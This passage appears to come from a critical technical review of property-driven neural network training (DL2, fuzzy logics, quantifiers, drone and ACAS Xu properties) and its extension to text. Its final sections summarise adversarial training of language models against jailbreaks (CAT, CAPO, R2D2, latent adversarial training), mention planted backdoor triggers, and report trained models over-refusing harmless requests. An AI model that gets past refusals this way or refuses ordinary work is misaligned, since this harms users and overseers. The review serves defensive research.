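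Another possible explanation for the losses is that robust classification needs more examples. Casadio and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Raghunathan and colleagues in which the trade-off disappears as the training set grows. The 2024 comparison didn't vary the amount of training data, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. The Lipschitz result on Fashion-MNIST suggests a third possibility, that training finds a poor compromise when a better one exists.

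### What the comparison of logics settles

No logic gives the best results in every test. Fuzzy logic does better than DL2 on standard robustness, and Łukasiewicz logic has the highest constraint security on traffic signs. On two "if-then" properties, product logic gives the best combined results, with two different translations of "if".

Flinkow and colleagues conclude that strong gradients matter more than theoretical properties such as shadow-lifting. The traffic-sign results support the claim about shadow-lifting, since the two logics that have it, DL2 and product, came last among the trained networks. The results give less support to the claim about strong gradients. Łukasiewicz logic did best even though the slope of its "and" is zero over half of its domain, while DL2, whose "and" has a slope of 1 everywhere, did worst.

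DL2 and Łukasiewicz logic treat "and" nearly the same way. When we convert truth values to losses, both add the losses of the two parts, but Łukasiewicz logic caps the sum at 1. The gap between 88.61% and 94.21% must therefore come mainly from other differences, such as how they translate "or" and comparisons, or from chance.

Chance could easily explain the smaller gaps in the 2024 figures, which are reported without a measure of spread. A lead of one or two points in a single run is weak evidence because results can vary widely between runs. In their 2026 work on Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), Flinkow and colleagues trained each network five times. On a property that required the correct digit to keep the highest score within a radius of 0.2, DL2's constraint security averaged 70.4%, with a standard deviation of 34 points.

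A more serious problem with the ranking is that the 2024 comparison searches for counterexamples using the loss of the logic each network was trained with, so networks trained with different logics are tested differently. In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues attacked networks using the loss of their own training logic, then attacked the same networks using QLL's loss. For the highest-score property, the constraint security of networks trained with Gödel logic fell from 94.7% to 0.3%, and that of networks trained with DL2 fell from 70.4% to 23.1%. Networks trained with QLL scored 67.7%. Gödel logic had looked best because its own loss was poor at finding violations. The 2024 ranking may have the same error, although its searches used more restarts.

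Flinkow and colleagues report that QLL did better than the other logics throughout, but they call their experiments "purely demonstrative" because the networks, datasets and properties are so simple. Their clearest evidence about gradients comes from a property that contains no "and" or "or" and only requires the raw score of the correct class to stay above a threshold. For this property, QLL and the signal temporal logic (STL) loss are identical, and they differ from DL2 only in continuing to fall once the property holds. Under the QLL attack, both reached 100% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, while DL2 reached 62.7% and 39.4%. Logical laws can't explain this gap, because the property has no connectives for them to apply to. A loss that continues to fall helps the search and also pushes the score well past the threshold. But this is again a raw-score property, which a network can satisfy by raising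 all ten scores together, so the 100% is little evidence that it still classifies the image correctly.

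## Which "for all" statements can the search cover?

Constraint security concerns only small regions around test images, but users of a network often want to know more. The claim "the property holds for all inputs" can mean three different things. In the table, T is the training set and D is the distribution the data come from.

| Claim | In symbols | What it covers on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training-set claim | for all x ∈ T and all z ∈ B(x; ε): φ(z) | the neighbourhoods of the 60,000 training images |
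| Distribution claim | Pr over x ∼ D of [ for all z ∈ B(x; ε): φ(z) ] is close to 1 | the neighbourhoods of nearly all digits that people might write |
| Domain claim | for all z ∈ [0, 1]^784: φ(z) | every possible setting of the 784 pixels |

DL2 aims at the distribution claim. It maximises the probability that the property holds around an input x drawn from D, so "for all" covers only the points z near x. A network that violates the property near one image in a thousand still scores 99.9%, whichever images those are. This is a weakness for applications such as collision avoidance, because near-collisions are rare in ordinary flight. If D describes ordinary flight, a network could fail in all of them and still score well. The claim also applies only to data from D, so it gives little assurance about digits from a different scanner.

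Training can't use D directly, because nobody has a formula for the digits that people write. Fischer and colleagues replace it with uniform samples from T. So even if the inner search were perfect and the constraint loss fell to zero on every example, this would establish the constraint only for the training set. Whether it also holds for new digits depends on generalisation, as ordinary accuracy does.

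### How much of the pixel cube the training regions fill

An L∞ ball of radius 0.3 has sides of length 0.6, so its volume in 784 dimensions is 0.6^784, or about 10^−174. The set of all possible images, [0, 1]^784, has volume 1. Together, the balls around 60,000 training images fill at most

60,000 · 0.6^784 ≈ 10^−169

of it. The true share is far smaller, because a black pixel can only get lighter and a white one can only get darker. If every pixel were pure black or pure white, each ball would keep only 0.3 of the range in each dimension, and the total would be about 10^−405.

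A larger radius doesn't help much. A ball with ε = 0.5 around a mid-grey image would contain every image, but 60,000 balls with ε = 0.49 still fill less than 1% of the pixel cube because it has so many dimensions. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, and 100,000 cubes of radius 0.05 can tile the whole five-dimensional unit cube.

Nearly all of the pixel cube is noise that no camera or scanner will ever produce, so nobody cares what a digit classifier does with it. Requiring robustness over the whole cube would also make the classifier useless. Suppose no output probability could change by more than 0.1 between any two images within an L∞ distance of 0.4. Any two images are at most 1 apart, so three steps of at most 0.4 lead from one to the other. No probability could then differ by more than 0.3 between any two images, and the network could never be 90% sure that one image is a seven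 and 90% sure that another isn't.

But the volume calculation matters for real digits too. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white, a change of nearly 1, so the shifted digit lies outside the ball around the original. A new person's handwriting will presumably differ from every training image by more than 0.3 in at least one pixel. The balls around the training images therefore contain few or none of the digits the network will be given in use.

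### Does the property carry over to new images?

On MNIST, the trained constraint seems to carry over well to images outside the training set. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* trained a small convolutional network to keep its outputs from changing by more than 0.05 within a radius of 0.3, then tested it near unseen images. Constraint security rose from 0.49% with ordinary training to 92.38% with DL2, while prediction accuracy fell from 99.30% to 96.96%. Training with a fuzzy logic reached 92.18% constraint security, but prediction accuracy fell to 86.27%. With MNIST's usual 10,000 test images, the sampling error on 92% is about half a percentage point. Violations that the search missed could cause a larger error.

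Results on harder datasets are less encouraging. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) studied networks trained against PGD attacks on several image collections, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. As training went on, the networks kept getting more robust near the training images, but past a certain point they became less robust near test images. The researchers call this robust overfitting. Long training usually harms ordinary accuracy much less. Stopping early recovered most of the lost robustness and matched the gains from nearly all the more elaborate training methods proposed by then. None of the usual remedies for overfitting, such as extra regularisation or data augmentation, did much better on its own than stopping early.

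Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) later qualified that last finding in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*. They found that augmentation helps considerably when the final network averages the weights from many training steps. Their best CIFAR-10 network trained without outside data classified about 60% of test images correctly under attacks of radius 8/255. This is much better than earlier results, but still far below the accuracy that networks reach on unaltered images.

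These studies concern one property, keeping the right label, and use a loss that never quite reaches zero. DL2's loss reaches zero, which may or may not reduce robust overfitting. A direct test would compare constraint security near training images with constraint security near test images after every epoch, but *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* reports only test results, for the best of the last ten epochs. Choosing the best epoch is also a mild form of early stopping, so it could hide a decline late in training.

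### From cubes to hyper-rectangles

The same radius for every coordinate makes sense for pixels, which all have the same unit and range. A controller may take a distance in feet, a speed and an angle, and a change of 0.3 means something different for each. A hyper-rectangle allows a separate lower bound l and upper bound u for each of the m coordinates:

H(l, u) = { z : lᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ uᵢ for i = 1, …, m }

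An L∞ ball is the special case where lᵢ = xᵢ − ε and uᵢ = xᵢ + ε. Projection is still clipping, but when inputs have very different ranges, rescaling them lets one step size work for all of them. An angle in radians varies by about 6 at most and a distance in feet by thousands, so without rescaling, the same step would either barely change the distance or jump across the whole range of angles.

*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* accepts properties of the form

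for all z: P(z) ⟹ Q(f(z))

The system turns P, the condition on the input, into a region, and Q, the condition on the network's output, into a loss. A bound on one coordinate becomes a slab of the input space, and "and" becomes the overlap of two regions. The formal definition also translates "or" as a union and "not" as a complement, but these usually produce regions that are not hyper-rectangles. For example, "z₁ is not between 0.2 and 0.8" leaves two separate intervals. The paper avoids such regions by limiting P to constant lower and upper bounds for each coordinate. A user could also split such a region into hyper-rectangles and search each one, because a property holds on a union exactly when it holds on every part.

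The bounds don't have to refer to a training example at all. Property 2 of ACAS Xu applies when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. Neither angle has a bound, so both take their full range. In that box, "clear of conflict" must never get the highest score, which in these networks marks the worst choice. (The printed lower bounds include 60 feet per second for the intruder, which must be a misprint. It would make the search look at fast intruders instead of slow ones.)

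When the box is the same for every training example, the difference between training data and new data disappears for this property, because the worst loss in the box is also the same for every example and averaging doesn't change it. If the search found the true maximum and it was zero, the property would hold throughout the part of the domain that its condition describes, including situations that no flight log contains.

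The difficulty is now in the search, which has to explore one large region instead of many small ones. If the violations fill a box whose sides are a tenth as long as the region's in each of five dimensions, a random start has a 1 in 100,000 chance of landing in it. With 80 random starts, the chance that any of them lands there is below 0.1%, so finding a violation depends almost entirely on the gradient leading the search to the box.

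DL2's gradient can also be weak for this property. Q requires "clear of conflict" to score below at least one of the other four advisories, and DL2 translates this "or" of four comparisons into a product. If "clear of conflict" scores 0.1 above each of them, the loss is 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, and its slope with respect to each competing score is only 0.001. DL2's experiments don't test how much this matters. They include no region fixed for the whole domain, and the ACAS Xu training data are not public.

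### The glider drone

The framework's main experiment uses a simulated gliding drone modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber (*Alsomitra macrocarpa*). The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass and should descend along the line y = −x. Its controller takes six inputs: two velocities, the pitch angle and its rate of change, and the horizontal and vertical position. It outputs a position for the centre of mass between 0.181 and 0.193, where higher values pitch the drone down.

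Separate training runs targeted four properties. The table gives constraint security and the root mean square error (RMSE) of the DL2 network's predictions. The ordinary network had an RMSE of 3.6 × 10^−4.

| Property | Ordinary | DL2 | Best fuzzy logic | RMSE with DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Far above the line: output at least 0.187 | 34.38% | 98.44% | 98.44% | 6.6 × 10^−4 |
| 2. Close to the line at a suitable pitch: output from 0.184 to 0.19 | 0.00% | 95.31% | 85.94% | 1.0 × 10^−3 |
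| 3. Just above the line, fast and pitching down quickly: output at most 0.187 | 0.00% | 95.31% | 92.19% | 1.2 × 10^−3 |
| 4. Close to the line: output changes at most 0.3 times as much as the input | 0.00% | 71.88% | 93.75% | 1.8 × 10^−3 |

The gains are large, but so is the increase in error. The typical error grows from 3% of the output range, which is only 0.012 wide, to about 9% for property 2 and 15% for property 4. The study measures single outputs, not flights, so it doesn't show whether the drone still flies well with such errors.

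The ordinary controller also did poorly at random points, satisfying property 2 at 23.44% of them and property 3 at none. A few random tests would therefore have revealed the problem, unlike with the image networks. The search matters mainly for training and for the remaining cases.

Every percentage in the study is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that the tests used only 64 inputs. If so, 95.31% means 61 successes, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 87% to 99%. DL2's lead over fuzzy logic on property 3 would then come from two inputs. The difference on property 4, 46 successes against 60, is too large to dismiss as sampling noise.

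Some of the printed numbers can't describe the experiment as it ran. Property 3 defines "fast" as a forward velocity of at most −0.3, but the stated velocities run from 0.97 to 3.49. No input would qualify, so the property would always hold, yet the ordinary network scored 0%. For Property 4, two outputs in a range of 0.012 can break the limit of 0.3 only if the inputs are less than 0.04 apart, but the ordinary network broke it at 42% of random points. The experiment may have used rescaled inputs and outputs, in which case the limit of 0.3 doesn't apply to values in the stated units.

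### Regions that a box cannot describe

In the drone's original properties, "close to the line" means that the height y is within 2 metres of −h, where h is the drone's horizontal position. This region is a diagonal band, but a hyper-rectangle must have constant bounds, so the framework fixes h at its value in the training example x₀ instead of using its value at the searched point.

If read literally, this changes the property. If x₀ has a horizontal position of 40, "far above the line" becomes y ≥ −38, with no condition on the searched point's own horizontal position. A drone at h = 1 and y = −30 satisfies this inequality, although it is 29 metres below the line. Property 1 would then require the network to pitch the drone down even further. The small error for property 1 suggests that the code keeps the horizontal position near that of x₀, because a network that had to pitch down almost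 everywhere would probably fit the data much worse.

The paper presents such dependent bounds as a limitation of hyper-rectangles. Projected gradient descent can still handle them, because DL2 only requires a convex region with a fast projection, and a diagonal band has one. For example, the point (h, y) = (10, −5) has h + y = 5, but the band requires h + y to be at most 2. Subtracting half of the excess from each coordinate gives the nearest allowed point, (8.5, −6.5). Combining the band with limits on the other inputs is harder, because projecting onto the band can push a point out of the box, and clipping it to the box can push it back out of the band. Alternating between the two projections eventually gives an allowed point, but adds computation to every step. A user could also divide the band into thin boxes. If the band is 4 metres high, slices half a metre wide, each containing a box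 3.5 metres high, would cover 87.5% of it.

Other regions are harder to project onto. A region with many slanted sides has no simple projection formula, so every search step would have to solve a separate optimisation problem. The convex hull of a set of examples, the smallest convex region that contains them, would fit the data more closely than a box, but *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* cites earlier work that found that constructing it takes too much computation. Nobody can write down the region that contains "all photographs of a stop sign", so the search cannot project onto it.

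A condition without a fast projection has to stay in the loss, so the search may end slightly outside the intended region, at a point that is not a counterexample.

### Several inputs, and "there exists"

A property can compare more than one free input, as DL2's Lipschitz condition does:

for all z ∈ B(x; ε) and all z′ ∈ B(x′; ε): ‖f(z) − f(z′)‖₂ < L · ‖z − z′‖₂

The search changes both points at once and projects each onto its own ball, so it can treat consecutive "for all" quantifiers as one. But the number of training regions grows quickly. MNIST has about 1.8 billion pairs of training images, and giving every image a new partner in each of 200 epochs would cover at most 12 million of them, or 0.7%.

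The drone's Lipschitz property is weaker than DL2's because it fixes one of the two points at the training example. Suppose a function is 0 near the example and jumps to 0.3 at a distance of 1. It satisfies a Lipschitz limit of 0.3 measured from the example, but two points on either side of the jump can exceed that limit by any factor if they are close enough together. DL2's version rules out such a jump wherever its neighbourhoods include both sides.

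A search can prove a "there exists" statement by finding an example, whereas it can only disprove a "for all" statement. DL2's query mode answers questions such as whether some image within a certain distance of a photograph of a deer gets the label "truck". If the search finds such an image, the statement is true, and anyone can check the image. If the search runs out of time first, the statement could still be true or false.

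The same reversal would help in training. For "there exists a z with φ(z)", the relevant loss is the smallest value of L(φ) in the region. An imperfect search can only overestimate this minimum, so finding a loss of zero proves the statement for that example at the current weights. With "for all", an imperfect search can underestimate the largest loss, so finding a loss of zero doesn't prove the statement.

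Mixed statements are much harder, because the order of the quantifiers matters. *Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems* (2023) works this out for linear functions. Suppose a drone's deviation is 2w + v, where the steering w and the wind v are both between −1 and 1, and the target is 0.5. For every wind v, the steering w = (0.5 − v)/2 hits the target, but no single steering works for every wind. If the loss is the distance from the target, choosing w after seeing v gives a worst loss of 0, while choosing w first gives a worst loss of at least 1.

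DL2's training objective does not cover statements of the form "for all v there exists w". Training on one would require a search for w inside every step of the search for v. DL2 uses 600 gradient computations for each MNIST search, so the nested version would need 360,000 for each training example. Updating v and w together would take less computation, but it could solve the wrong problem, since nothing forces w to respond to v.

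The errors can also go in either direction. Missing a good w in the inner search produces a false violation, while missing a bad v in the outer search leaves a real one undetected. The resulting loss is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true loss.

A second network g can remove the inner "there exists" by computing a choice w = g(v) for each v. The training target then becomes "for all v, φ(v, g(v))", which is an ordinary "for all" property. Logicians call g a Skolem function. This is often natural in control problems, because the controller is already a function that maps each situation to a response.

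### Putting "for all" into the logic

DL2 leaves quantifiers out of its formulas, and several groups have tried to put them in. Ślusarz and colleagues gave their language, the Logic of Differentiable Logics, symbols for both "for all" and "there exists". For a finite set, such as the 784 pixels of an image, "for all" becomes a long "and". For an infinite set they use what they call a minimised expected value. They reverse DL2's sign, so that 0 is true and negative values are false, and let x_min be the point where the formula's value g is lowest. "For all" then has the value

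lim as γ → 0 of ∫ p(x) g(x) dx, taken over the ball of radius γ around x_min

where p is the probability density of the inputs. "There exists" uses the point with the highest value.

As printed, this definition fails for ordinary densities. As the ball shrinks to a point, the integral goes to 0 whenever p and g are bounded, and in DL2's version 0 means true. Dividing by the probability of the ball would fix this. If g is continuous and p is continuous and positive near x_min, the limit is then g(x_min), the worst value. This limit doesn't depend on the density, so a rare input counts as much as a common one. This is the domain claim, which DL2's objective replaces with a probability over data points.

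The definition applies to any formula, including one that already contains quantifiers, so users can nest quantifiers freely. However, two statements with the same meaning can have different values. For example, "for all z, P and Q" means the same as "for all z, P, and for all z, Q". Suppose z ranges from 0 to 1, and the loss is z for P and 1 − z for Q. DL2 adds the losses of statements joined by "and", so the first version has a loss of 1, the maximum of z + (1 − z), and the second has a loss of 1 + 1 = 2. Ślusarz and colleagues note that among the logics they studied, only Gödel logic avoids such differences, because its "and", like its "for all", takes the worst value.

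Mathematical logic provides good support for using worst and best values. *Continuous first order logic and local stability* (2008) studies a logic in which truth is a number between 0 and 1, and uses the supremum for "for all" and the infimum for "there exists". (These are the maximum and minimum, extended to cases where no point attains them.) The paper argues that they are the only possible counterparts of the usual quantifiers in that logic. A universal statement in this logic has the form sup φ = 0, which matches the condition that the largest DL2 loss in a region is zero.

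Combining quantifiers with connectives that suit training is harder. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), only Gödel logic, among several known fuzzy logics, stays sound and complete with quantifiers. Gödel logic's "and", though, passes a gradient to only one of its parts. Capucci and colleagues' Quantitative Linear Logic avoids this problem, but their theorem linking its losses to satisfaction covers only formulas without quantifiers.

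Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, used the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq, to define these logics in a common framework. In their account, the input condition P defines a subset of the inputs, much as a type in a programming language restricts the values of a variable. "For all" appears in the training objective as a maximum over this subset:

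min over θ of [ max over z satisfying P of L_Q(z) ]

The formula contains no average over data, so it expresses the domain claim directly. But the quantifier is still outside the differentiable logic, which translates only the output condition Q. Affeldt and colleagues call quantifiers for such logics a long-standing open problem, though they believe it is close to being solved. Flinkow and colleagues also treat "for all" as the maximum in their 2026 training objective, but they place that maximum inside an average over the data distribution, as DL2 does.

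Even with a better definition of "for all", training would have to approximate the maximum with a limited search and D with a sample.

One proposal replaces the maximum with something smoother. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* credits Capucci with the idea of reading quantifiers as p-means, which for a loss L over a region have the form

(average of L^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 the p-mean is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. Every violating input contributes to the gradient, not only the worst one. If the loss is 0.5 in a millionth of the region and 0 elsewhere, the p-mean is 0.0000005 for p = 1, about 0.13 for p = 10 and about 0.44 for p = 100. A high p therefore keeps the exact value well above zero even when violations are rare. But an estimate from random points would need about a million of them to include one violation on average, so training would still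 need a search directed toward violations.

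## Does the method carry over to text and language models?

The method carries over only in part. Researchers can run the same search on the vectors that represent text inside a network, and training on the counterexamples it finds makes classifiers and language models harder to fool. But almost all the points in the search regions don't correspond to any text, and the regions leave out many ways of rewording a sentence. Developers also have no formula for the property they want a language model to have.

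### Why a gradient step lands on no word

Networks take text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and look up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. Suppose the token "safe" has the vector (1, 0) and the nearest other token has (0.6, 0.7). A gradient step of length 0.1 might end at (0.93, 0.07), which is not the vector of any token. Rounding to the nearest token gives "safe" again and undoes the step. A much larger step could reach another token, but the gradient at "safe" predicts the loss poorly that far away.

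DL2 needs a convex region with a fast projection, but a set of separate points isn't convex. Trying every possibility takes too long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about a million ways to change one token in a 20-token prompt, and about 10^94 prompts of that length. Minervini and Riedel instead edited sentences directly. Most later work searches among the vectors, even though the results are not text.

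Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call the general problem the embedding gap. Let e be the function that turns a sentence into a vector, and f the network. Users want f(e(s)) to have some property for sentences s, but the search evaluates f(z) for vectors z.

If the property holds at every point of a region, it also holds for every sentence whose vector lies there. Requiring it at vectors that correspond to no sentence is stricter than necessary, which can reduce accuracy. A more serious problem is that the region may contain too few sentences. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* points out that a ball around one sentence's vector may contain no other valid sentence. In that case, a proof for the ball would cover only one sentence.

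### Boxes around groups of sentences

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, tried to draw regions that contain more sentences. They worked on two chatbot filters. One has to recognise when a user asks whether the chatbot is human, because proposed laws would require a truthful answer. The other has to recognise medical questions. In both, an existing language network turns the sentence into a vector, and a small classifier with 30 inputs decides whether the sentence belongs to the class.

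Casadio and colleagues generated several altered versions of each sentence and drew the smallest hyper-rectangle around all their vectors. The alterations included typing errors ("Are you a robt?"), word edits such as a change of tense, and rewrites by the language model Polyjuice. The vectors (0.1, 0.5), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8), for example, give a box from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first coordinate and from 0.4 to 0.8 in the second. Before drawing the boxes, they rotated the data to line up its main directions of variation with the axes, which makes the boxes tighter. During training, PGD searched each box with a different step size for each coordinate, because the boxes are wider in some directions than in others.

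They generated 144,500 altered robot questions and 11,209 altered medical questions, and counted how many fell inside at least one region. They also ran verifiers, programs that try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in a region. In the last column of the table, PGD training used the same kind of region that the verifiers checked.

| Region around each sentence | Altered sentences inside | Regions proved, ordinary training | Regions proved, PGD training |
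|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions: cube, radius 0.005 | 1.95% | 88.67% | 98.22% |
| Robot questions: cube, radius 0.05 | 38.47% | 1.79% | 18.46% |
| Robot questions: box from word edits | 47.67% | 11.69% | 45.12% |
| Medical: cube, radius 0.005 | 0.09% | 97.86% | 99.60% |
| Medical: cube, radius 0.05 | 28.49% | 37.96% | 62.57% |
| Medical: box from Polyjuice rewrites | 28.74% | 61.57% | 82.24% |

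The smallest cubes are easy to prove and almost useless. Only 10 of the 11,209 altered medical questions lie in one. (Casadio and colleagues used a less precise verifier for these cubes, so the true shares of safe regions may be even higher.)

The word-edit boxes have about the same average volume as the cubes of radius 0.05, but they contain more of the altered robot questions. Before PGD training, the verifier can also prove over six times as many word-edit boxes as cubes. The Polyjuice boxes are easier to prove than the larger medical cubes and have about 200 times the volume, but they contain hardly any more sentences.

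The study doesn't measure how often the boxes contain human rephrasings, such as "Am I speaking with a person?" for "Are you a robot?", which changes nearly every word. These percentages cover only typing errors and word edits for the robot questions, and the medical set adds only machine rewrites. Casadio and colleagues also built the boxes from the same kinds of alteration. Some edits, such as changing a verb's tense, have only one or two possible results, so some test sentences may be identical to sentences that defined a box.

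### What training inside the boxes achieves

PGD training made many more regions provable and lowered test accuracy by only about one percentage point on each dataset. Casadio and colleagues attribute the success to the information about sentence variants that the boxes contain. Their medical results support this. Training in the Polyjuice boxes made 82.24% of them provable, compared with 66.22% after training in plain cubes of radius 0.05 and 38.22% after adding the Polyjuice rewrites to the training data without any search. The robot questions support the claim less well, because training in the word-edit boxes made 45.12% of them provable, only slightly more than the 41.93% after training in plain cubes.

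The quality of the boxes depends on the alterations that define them. In a second set of experiments, Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna, an open chatbot model, to rephrase the sentences. It turned "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. Two annotators checked 50 rephrasings from the robot dataset. One judged that 20% no longer had the right label, and the other judged that 24% didn't. They often disagreed about individual sentences, so these figures are rough. A box that includes such a rephrasing trains the classifier to mislabel it, and a verifier can then prove that the classifier always does so.

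Larger boxes also led to more false alarms. Casadio and colleagues trained on boxes that combined typing errors, word edits and Vicuna's rephrasings, then tested the filter on altered robot questions and other sentences. The share of robot questions it caught rose from 71.86% to 94.66%, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 94.77% to 81.25%. With vectors from a larger language model, it caught 98.99%, but only 58.46% of its alarms were correct. Half of the sentences in the original dataset are robot questions, so about half of the alarms would be correct even if a filter flagged everything. If the test set was also evenly split, the larger model's results on unaltered sentences imply that the filter flagged about two thirds of those that were not robot questions.

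Casadio and colleagues argue that false alarms are acceptable in a safety filter because they cause inconvenience but no legal or safety breach. This argument is reasonable for the smaller model, but a chatbot whose filter interrupts most ordinary questions would not be very useful.

### Perturbing a language model's input vectors

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can often get past the refusal by rewording a request or adding text to it. R2D2 (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) trains a model against such added text, but has to search for it among real tokens. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) replaces that search with PGD on the token vectors.

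Each of their training examples has a harmful request x, a harmful answer ŷ and a safe answer y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." Let E(x) be the list of token vectors for the request. With the weights fixed, the inner search adds a change δᵢ to the vector of each token i:

δ* = the δ that maximises log p(ŷ | E(x) + δ), with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every i

The search takes ten steps. The radius ε is 5% to 10% of the average length of a token vector, depending on the model. Two vectors of average length at right angles are 1.41 times that length apart, or 14 to 28 times ε, so the ball of radius ε around a token probably contains no other token. *MixAT* (2025) also notes that the perturbed vectors generally don't correspond to any tokens.

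The outer update then keeps δ* fixed and changes the weights to reduce

−log p(y | E(x) + δ*) + log p(ŷ | E(x) + δ*) − log p(a | q)

The first term makes the safe answer more likely, and the second makes the harmful one less likely. The third keeps the model useful by training it to give a good answer a to an ordinary question q. Mazeika and colleagues had found that, without such a term, a model can learn to refuse everything.

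This method is called CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues also tested a variant, CAPO, which needs no ordinary questions. CAPO trains the model to raise the logarithm of the ratio between the safe and harmful answers' probabilities by a fixed amount over the original model. Exceeding that amount raises the loss, so training is less likely to push the model towards refusing everything.

### What stands in for the property

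DL2 starts from a formula over the network's outputs. Here the property is "the answer is harmless", which nobody has written as a formula, so the two target answers take the formula's place. DL2 could express a narrower rule, such as p(ŷ | z) ≤ 0.001 for one harmful answer ŷ, but a model could satisfy that rule and still give the same dangerous information in different words. A full formula would have to cover every harmful answer, and no one can list them all.

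The value of the loss therefore has no logical meaning, whereas in DL2 a loss of zero means that the property holds at that input. If a perturbed request gives the safe answer a probability of 0.01 and the harmful one 0.2, the first two terms add up to 3.0. If training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.001, the sum falls to −6.8, but no value of the sum shows that the answer is harmless.

The sum can also fall without limit as the harmful answer becomes less likely. In CAT, Xhonneux and colleagues therefore reduce the slope of each of these two terms to a thousandth of its original value once that term passes a chosen cutoff. DL2 has a built-in stopping point, because its loss becomes flat when the property holds.

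### Perturbing internal activations

A search can also change the numbers inside the network instead of its input vectors. This is called latent adversarial training. Let g be the first layers of the network and h the rest, so that the ordinary output is h(g(x)). The training objective becomes

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over δ ∈ S of L(h(g(x) + δ), y) ]

Latent adversarial training uses the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues but perturbs a hidden layer instead of the input. Casper and colleagues proposed it for language models and other networks in 2024. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, the search Casper and colleagues used was untargeted, meaning that it increased the ordinary training loss rather than aiming for a particular harmful answer. In some cases, the method helped models forget triggers, which are phrases planted in the training data to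 set off unwanted behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues used latent adversarial training to reduce harmful behaviour. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes their method as one that doesn't rely on explicit prompts that make the model fail. This could be an advantage when developers don't know which phrase triggers the failure. A search in small balls around ordinary prompts is unlikely to find that phrase. But the phrase has to act through the model's activations, so a search at a hidden layer may produce a similar effect without it. However, the perturbed activations may be ones that no prompt can produce, so training can target failures that would never occur.

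### Does this protect against real prompts?

Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters against attacks that use real text, and their training made the models considerably more robust on average. When they trained one model with CAPO's loss but without perturbations, it became no more robust, so the search for perturbations seems to matter. Under an attack in which another language model rewrites the request, CAT reduced the success rate to 10%, compared with 40% for a related model trained with R2D2. The attack still often succeeded against two of the other models trained with CAT.

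The tests used only 40 harmful requests, so these two rates correspond to 4 and 16 successes. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. One model trained with CAPO resisted every attack in the main tests, but with only 40 attempts, the true success rate of an attack could be as high as about 9%.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the vector attack and its loss under a search over real tokens. They suggest using the vector attack, which takes less computation, as a proxy for the token search. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a correlation computed from only four points, all versions of one model. Four such points are too few to show that the relationship holds for other models or attacks.

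The savings in computation are much clearer. R2D2 needs 2,570 passes through the network to find one adversarial example, while the vector search needs 20. One weight update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with the new methods, although R2D2's batches were four times larger. Over a whole training run, R2D2 used 299 times as many passes as CAPO. Even so, training with ten search steps is about ten times slower than ordinary fine-tuning. A single large step gave similar robustness but was slightly worse for the model's usefulness.

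The loss of usefulness is harder to measure. Every model trained with CAT scored somewhat lower on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. In separate runs with CAPO, larger values of ε made the models more robust but less useful, and the most robust models were useless.

Standard tests can also miss refusals, because researchers often run them without the formatting that marks a message as part of a chat. With this formatting, the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but accepted "Could you please tell me a story?" It also refused a dangerous request phrased as a command but accepted it as a polite question. Xhonneux and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own models, though these refused far fewer harmless requests. The harmful examples in the training data are mostly blunt commands, so the models had partly learned to refuse that style of sentence.

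Later work has tried to close the gap between vectors and text. *MixAT* adds some attacks on real tokens to the vector search, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* reports that MixAT's running time is close to that of CAT and CAPO. The same paper cites 2025 work by Fu and colleagues, which gives theoretical and experimental evidence that training with real added text also protects against much longer additions. The length a model can resist grows with the square of the length used in training.

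*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers the first theoretical explanation of why training on perturbed vectors helps a model resist attacks that use real prompts. Fu and Wang study a simplified transformer (the type of network behind language models) that turns each input into a vector with a matrix W and learns linear functions from examples in its input. They prove an upper bound on the trained model's error under attack, and this bound falls as the training radius ε grows.

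Intuitively, if W stretches no input by more than a factor σ, an input change of length r moves the vector by at most σr. A ball of radius ε around the vector therefore covers every input change up to ε/σ. The stretching factors of a matrix are its singular values, and the bound is best when none of them is very large or very small. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty to CAT that keeps the singular values of the embedding matrix close together. They report a better balance between robustness and usefulness across six language models and six attacks.

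The experiments support the penalty, but the theory leaves out the main difficulty with text. It treats inputs as random lists of real numbers that the simulated attacker can shift by any small amount, as with pixels. Real attackers have to replace or add whole tokens, which usually moves the input well outside the balls used in training. The theory therefore doesn't explain why training inside those balls helps against real attacks.

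## What does it show when the search finds no counterexample?

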